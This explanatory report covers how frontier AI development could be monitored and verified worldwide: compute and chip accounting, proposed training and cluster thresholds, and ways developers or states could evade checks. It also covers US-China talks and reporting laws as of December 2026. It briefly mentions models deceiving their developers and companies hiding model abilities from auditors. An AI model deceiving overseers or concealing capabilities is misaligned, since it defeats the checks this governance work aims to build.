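# Monitoring AI development worldwide and detecting secret projects

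## What global monitoring of AI would involve

Global monitoring of AI development would mean tracking who is building the most capable AI models, what equipment they use and whether they keep to agreed rules. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do something similar for nuclear material, checking that states do not divert uranium and plutonium to weapons. No organisation has that job for AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one would have to check. Most of their proposals start from the fact that building the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips.

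Such models, and the work of building them, are usually called frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines the term as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. This definition is relative, so the models an agency watches this year will not be the ones it needs to watch in three years.

### Models, chips and FLOP

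A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means finding good values for them. A computer feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the weights to compute an answer without changing them. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people can use as much computing power on inference as it did on training.

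Both activities consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of these in parallel. Operators house the chips in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links. A group of chips working together on one job is called a cluster, and computing power in general is called compute.

FLOP is the common measure of how much compute a training run consumes. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run gives a rough idea of the model's scale. To turn that total into chips and days, an analyst needs the speed of the chip and the share of that speed which engineers achieve in practice. The standard reference chip is the H100 from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. It can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that,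 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The conversion is then:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share achieved × 86,400 seconds)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in laws and treaty proposals, needs roughly 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, since one H100 at 40% utilization delivers about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The run's duration depends on how many chips share the work.

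| H100s | Days, 16-bit arithmetic | Days, 8-bit arithmetic | Power, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 (eight years) | 1,460 (four years) | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 290 | 145 | 10 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 | 15 | 100 megawatts |

The power figures include servers, networking and cooling as well as the chips. Ten megawatts is about what 8,000 American homes use on average.

How much training a site can do depends partly on the precision of its arithmetic, because chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a training run takes roughly half the time in 8-bit if the method tolerates the extra rounding. An inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would underestimate the capacity of such a site by about half.

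Few large clusters consist only of H100s, so analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, counting a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as two. The unit is convenient but crude. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models. A total in H100-equivalents is a fair guide to how much training a collection of chips could support, but a poorer guide to how many users it could serve.

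The table shows that smaller, less conspicuous projects take longer. A thousand chips would fit in a large room, but a project that needed eight years for one run would finish long after everyone else had moved on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore limited their analysis in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, to "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. By the same arithmetic as in the table, five thousand H100s running for ninety days would yield about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To monitor below that scale, they argue, an agency would have to intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and it would have difficulty distinguishing a small violation from statistical noise in its samples. They add that the threshold could be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since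 frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

These conversions change over time. Newer chips do more work per watt, factories make more of them, and better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a given level of capability forever. They think governments could use verification to monitor the most advanced AI development, so that they understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

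### Why chips rather than data or ideas

Many properties of a frontier model are hard to establish by inspecting it, even for the people who built it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything about it to an outsider. Baker and colleagues point out that testing the products companies sell would miss everything that is not for sale, such as a disinformation operation or unsafe research inside a laboratory.

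Compute is a better target for monitoring. Frontier training requires it, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN board. Compute is also physical, so it takes up floor space, draws power and can be counted, and a government can withhold it. Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of them. An agency tracing the chips would therefore begin with a short list of firms.

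The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and someone can explain a better training method in a conversation. Electricity is easy to meter, but it is used for everything from aluminium smelting to air conditioning. A finished model is easy to carry, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

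Counting chips can miss the use of a stolen or copied model, because whoever has it skips the expensive training and may need only a modest number of chips to run it. Baker and colleagues concede that frontier AI might be dangerous even without running at large scale. Chip counts work well for detecting the training of a new frontier model but poorly for detecting the secret use of an existing one.

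### Four questions for the inspector

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are easy to confuse. Monitoring means gathering information, with or without the consent of those being observed; satellite photography of building sites is monitoring even if no treaty exists. Verification means using the available information to decide whether a particular party has followed a rule. Enforcement is what happens to a party that has broken the rule, from trade sanctions to the loss of access to chips. In the nuclear case, the IAEA handles verification and refers apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and those governments decide how to respond. In AI, the line between verification and enforcement can blur, because a chip that blocks unapproved jobs would do both at the same time.

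Writing about verification borrows two words from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, whether a company or a whole state, and the verifier is the party that checks. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, the prover begins by declaring what large clusters it owns and what it does with them. The verifier then has four things to establish:

1. Are the declared activities described truthfully?
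2. Do those activities, as described, meet the rule?
3. Is all use of the known chips accounted for?
4. Are there chips that the verifier does not know about?

The questions call for different kinds of work. A developer might report a modest training run when the chips performed a larger one. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips computed. Another developer might report everything honestly and still break the rule, for example by training on data that includes prohibited biological sequences. The verifier then has to run the right tests to detect the violation. Accounting for the known chips is closer to bookkeeping. If a site has 50,000 chips and its declared jobs explain the work of only 35,000, the verifier needs an explanation for the other 15,000. The search for unknown chips relies on shipping records, satellite images, power lines and informants, because nothing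 the prover hands over can settle whether such chips exist.

In arms-control terms, a declaration is correct if the declared chips do what the prover stated, and complete if the prover has left out no relevant chip.

The scheme is meant to leave no gaps. If every declared use is compliant and no undeclared use exists, then there is no violation at the scale in question. A scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the easiest way round it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a 90% chance of catching a falsified training record but only a 30% chance of catching a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat will build the data centre, so the agency's real chance of catching the violation is 30%, however well it checks records.

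The easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive, since a second data centre costs far more than a false entry in a log. A cheat could also combine some unreported use of known chips with some use of unknown chips, keeping each too small to trigger a response. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this. If the limit is 10,000 chips, anything above 5,000 in either category would count as a breach.

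### Companies, cheating states and outsiders

How hard the four questions are to answer depends on who is being monitored. A cooperative company wants the verifier to believe it. It will open its records and admit inspectors, and its main worry is that they, or someone who hacks them, will steal its model weights and methods. The difficulty in this case is proving compliance without revealing secrets. The verifier still has to check, because competition puts even well-meaning managers under pressure to cut corners.

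A state that signs an agreement and then cheats is much harder to monitor. It can order companies on its territory to lie, threaten employees who talk, and use its own intelligence services to deceive the verifier. All four questions stay open, and the agency must assume that somebody competent is trying to exploit the one it is least able to answer. It is also harder to assign blame, since a violation in a rented data centre might be the work of the customer, the owner or the government behind either. Baker and colleagues propose requiring owners and governments to report violations they are in a position to notice, so that those who stay silent come under suspicion.

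A state or group that never joined has declared nothing, so the verifier has no description or account to check and can only search for unknown chips. It has no right of entry and relies on whatever it can learn from outside. A non-member state could also rent its chips to a member that wants to evade the rules. The UN board notes that developers can already escape controls tied to location by renting capacity in another country. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy in advance to keep large numbers of chips inside cooperative states, which would make an outsider's cluster smaller but no easier to detect.

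### Where matters stand in December 2026

Some of the people an agency would watch have asked for the means to monitor AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 4 August it had more than 1,300 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies (the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 29 July 2026).

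The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the design of their own successors. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains the request by saying that a company that slows down alone loses the lead to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can confirm everyone is slowing at the same time. Nolan also found the wording careful and slightly vague. The statement is good evidence that people inside the industry want verification, but it is no evidence that verification would work. In September, the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI went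 further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace among themselves.

Any worldwide scheme would also need the United States and China, whose talks have so far been about other subjects. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks, two years after the Geneva meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that gap remarkable given the pace of the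 technology.

The September summit between the US and China in Washington produced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official summaries reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are a few sentences each. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Ahead of the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would lay useful groundwork for deciding whether a declared model meets a rule, but it would not help anyone find undeclared models.

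At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither government has published verification terms, such as a duty to declare chips or a right to visit data centres.

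The US government has meanwhile continued to restrict compute on its own. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

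## Choosing rules that can be checked

If Washington and Beijing negotiated verification terms, they would first have to settle what the rule limits, because that determines most of what inspectors have to do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered three possible aims. To confirm where a country's AI chips are, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. To confirm that those chips are not carrying out a large training run, they also need evidence of what the chips compute. To confirm a model's test results, they must establish that the tested model is the one the developer uses, and the science of testing models is still immature. Scher and Thiergart thought the ideal rule might allow only development that an international body had accepted as safe, but they judged AI safety too poorly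 understood for that and mostly analysed a limit on training compute instead.

Most proposals restrict something an inspector can measure as an indirect way to control something harder to measure, and a determined developer can exploit the difference between the two. Proposals use five main kinds of rule: caps on training compute, caps on the size of unregistered clusters, tests of what a model can do, limits on what chips and models are used for, and limits on research.

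### Caps on training compute

A training cap bans training runs above a set number of FLOP or requires a permit for them. To check compliance, a monitor has to find out which chips a run used and for how long, and rule out that several small jobs were parts of one large run.

Limits on training computation are attractive because a developer can calculate the total before starting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time training ends, a dangerous model may exist. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than one described in words. The draft treaty's precedent is the 1974 treaty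 in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The definitions address several possible loopholes. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so developers can't do more training by switching to less precise arithmetic. "Training" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from attempting tasks. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Because published weights can't be recalled, a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to any further training of models that predate the treaty.

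A developer that obeys the cap on training compute can still build a more capable model with better algorithms or data. It can also let a finished model use more compute on each answer, as OpenAI's o-series models do, and the cap does not cover that compute.

### Caps on unregistered clusters

A cluster cap requires owners to register any group of chips above a certain size and open it to inspection, whatever the chips are doing. The monitor has to find out how many chips are at a site and how they are connected, but a large unregistered cluster is a violation even if nobody has switched it on.

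Scher and colleagues set the limit very low. Owners must register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The memory limit is 16 times the 80 gigabytes on an H100, so it takes fewer chips to reach it if each has more memory. Two standard eight-chip servers don't need to be registered, but if a third is added in the same building, all three do. Chips in different buildings count together if they work on the same job or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections.

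The cluster limit supports the draft's training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, where their supervision of training begins. That assumes the chips run at full rated speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where their ban begins, would take about five years at that rate.

The obvious way to evade the rules is to scatter the chips. A hundred groups of 16 could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, ignoring the time lost to slow connections between them. The memory limit is meant to make such distributed training harder, and the draft also bans this kind of training outright. But if each group is small enough and the links are slow enough, the arrangement is illegal only because the groups are working on the same job, so the inspector again needs evidence of what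 the chips compute.

### Where the proposals set their limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only four contain thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts their limits on processing speed into equivalent numbers of H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

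| Proposal | Training ban above | Training licence or monitoring above | Cluster ban above | Cluster licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
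| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The strictest and loosest training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They set their limit slightly below the computation already used to train near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They describe their numbers as guesses, set low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

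In *A Narrow Path*, the cluster ban is stricter than the training ban. The largest cluster it permits would need about eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run at 40% utilization, so the training ban would rarely matter. Aguirre allows ten times as many chips, which could finish the same run in about 290 days, so both limits matter in that proposal.

Existing laws use similar compute thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

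### Tests of what a model can do

A capability rule directly addresses what governments worry about. A recent form limits pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, taken before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity, with lower values meaning better predictions. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer.

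A monitor would need access to the model and a common set of test texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble the texts fairly easily. Cheating is the harder problem. For example, a developer could build a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score, though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases have no clear answer, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several words at a time.

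An honest developer can also meet the limit while its models improve. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 for capability, against 127 for the earlier GPT-4o, although the two models' pretraining loss was about equal. Reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining loss is measured, accounted for much of the improvement.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. Those methods could leak to rivals, or produce a sudden jump if a company broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as a standard that the companies could amend once they saw how people gamed it.

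### Limits on use

A use limit leaves the chips in place but restricts what they can be used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, this research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%.

To check this, a monitor needs a record of every job. The company logs who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code, data or model it involved. It then classifies each job as capabilities work or something else and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

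Most of the difficulty is in classification. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. If a company answers customers' questions and later trains on some of the conversations, they count that part of its customer service as research too. A company could also mislabel research as safety work, or do it on compute that isn't logged. They conclude that a company under pressure to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%. That error would matter little if the target were a fall from 66% to 20%, but a good deal if it were a fall from 25% to 20%.

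Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs verified accounts of how compute is allocated, even if the restriction never mentions compute. For instance, a company barred from using its newest model internally can break the rule on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Governments could also restrict the use of finished models. Scher and Thiergart consider this hard to monitor, because the verifier has to know about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

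### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a treaty that limits only compute would let AI advance through better algorithms. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to check on through interviews and whistleblowers.

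The draft also gives inspectors something to look for in code. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run is evidence that someone has done forbidden research. The rule doesn't cover smaller runs, and a researcher can try out many ideas on a handful of chips.

Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite approach and opens all AI research to every party, so that everyone can see and run whatever any one researcher can. Governments then discuss what to ban. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness the heart of the plan. It means that no one has to define dangerous research in advance, but it also gives every improvement in training to anyone who has kept chips hidden, which is safe only if hidden clusters are too small to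 use it.

### How thresholds age

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to fall at the same rate to keep covering that capability:

threshold after t years = 10^26 ÷ g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, while Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table adds a slow case of 1.5-fold. Its last column gives the number of H100s needed to complete the run in 90 days at 40% utilization, which is about 33,000 at the start.

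| Yearly gain | Threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | H100s needed after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 900 |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a falling threshold most harms the search for hidden sites. Inspectors can still monitor registered chips and track new ones from the factory, however few chips a violation takes. But hidden data centres become harder to tell from ordinary buildings as they shrink, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection deteriorates below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the 90-day example, a covert project would drop below that size after about eight months if gains were sixfold a year, thirteen months if they were threefold, or nearly three years if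 they were 1.5-fold.

Nobody can be confident which row applies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold.

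But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A single yearly factor may therefore not be exactly right for any threshold. A limit of 10^26 FLOP could become outdated faster than one of 10^22, and a covert project with few chips might gain less from a new method than a large company would.

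Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the threefold rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss measure published by OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not measure g directly, but it is a reason to distrust rates from earlier years.

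An agreement therefore needs a quick way to change its thresholds. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

Lowering a threshold would add to the number of models regulators must handle, which will grow even under a fixed threshold as training budgets rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Higher thresholds would miss capable models that better algorithms have made possible to train with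 less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer evaluation. A long list is manageable if most of the models on it need only a brief look. It would take far more work under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run in person.

### Anthropic's training figures

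Kaplan, for example, reported on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company has since clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning.

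A rule that begins at 10^26 FLOPs would thus miss most of a leading developer's models for the year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left one serious incident, involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider models' capabilities and the speed of AI research.

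The overestimates also show how poorly outsiders can judge the size of a training run, which is a problem for a monitor. In a reply to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, described estimating the compute behind one group of Claude models partly from Anthropic's prices. Nesov first estimated about 50,000 H100s' worth, then cut that to about 25,000 after the disclosure. An agency that wants to enforce a limit on single runs will need evidence from inside the data centre.

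Clusters are easier to count than training runs. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run just under 10^26 FLOP every month and never break a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run. A rule based on cluster size would cover the same site from the day it opened, however efficient its owner's algorithms were. Anthropic's disclosure barely weakens such a rule for large companies, because they need chips for experiments and customers as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors could use registration to find the sites they need to check, though registration alone would not show whether a site had trained a dangerous model.

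A covert project, by contrast, may need only one successful run. backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and singled out Plan A, whose open research would be available to the owners of unmonitored chips. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. The claim covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would take about 290 days on 10,000 hidden H100s.

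## What outsiders can see of company and state projects today

Outsiders misjudged Anthropic's training runs because the company did not have to publish their size. Governments receive some information about frontier AI through laws and voluntary schemes, but nearly all of it concerns models that companies sell or are about to sell. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What and when | To whom | Maximum penalty | Status |
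|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing they will; serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A report with each release; incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
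| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above a compute threshold and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports before release, yearly outside audit; incidents within 72 hours | The public and state authorities | $3 million per violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
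| US order of 2 June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Access to a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners | Federal agencies | None | Operating, terms unpublished |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Internal checks and outside audits of safety controls | A committee of each company's board | None | First deadlines on 31 December |
| China, interim measures of 2023 | Providers of public AI services able to influence opinion | A security assessment, and details of the algorithm within ten working days of launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

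None of these rules requires owners to declare their chip clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order did, and it also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It covered any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The US government revoked the order in 2025 (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*), so a watchdog agency created now would inherit no register of chips.

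### Reporting laws in Europe and three American states

The EU requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP. This can happen before the model exists, because developers plan large runs months ahead. The duty covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, including Chinese ones, and publishing the weights does not remove it. If a company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The EU's fine is the only one in the table that increases with a company's revenue. It could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

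California's law is mostly about safety plans and accidents. A large developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could easily fall outside the definition.

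Illinois went further by requiring outside audits every year. It was the first American state to do so, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July.

In Europe and California, companies choose many of the standards they report against. The EU's code of practice calls for risk levels based on what a model can do, but lets each company define them. Bello describes one such standard at Anthropic, which had promised extra precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this threshold on a very literal reading, but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic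 may well have been right about the risk, but anyone comparing its reports from before and after May has to check which threshold each one used.

### The US government's voluntary schemes

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as power grid operators or hospitals that use early access to strengthen their defences. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu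 objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August and showed it to a handful of companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders who learn that a model had no government review therefore can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer declined to take part.

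Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that Chinese developers are outside it too, because it depends on cooperation with American companies. American officials know less about these excluded models than about the ones the framework covers.

People disagree about how voluntary the scheme is for American companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now need permission in practice. Lau and colleagues report that a White House official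 denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Either way, the government's leverage comes from delaying releases, so it doesn't extend to models that companies keep for their own use.

The September accord is voluntary too. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report the results to a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

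The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even when they finish, their findings will go to the company's own board.

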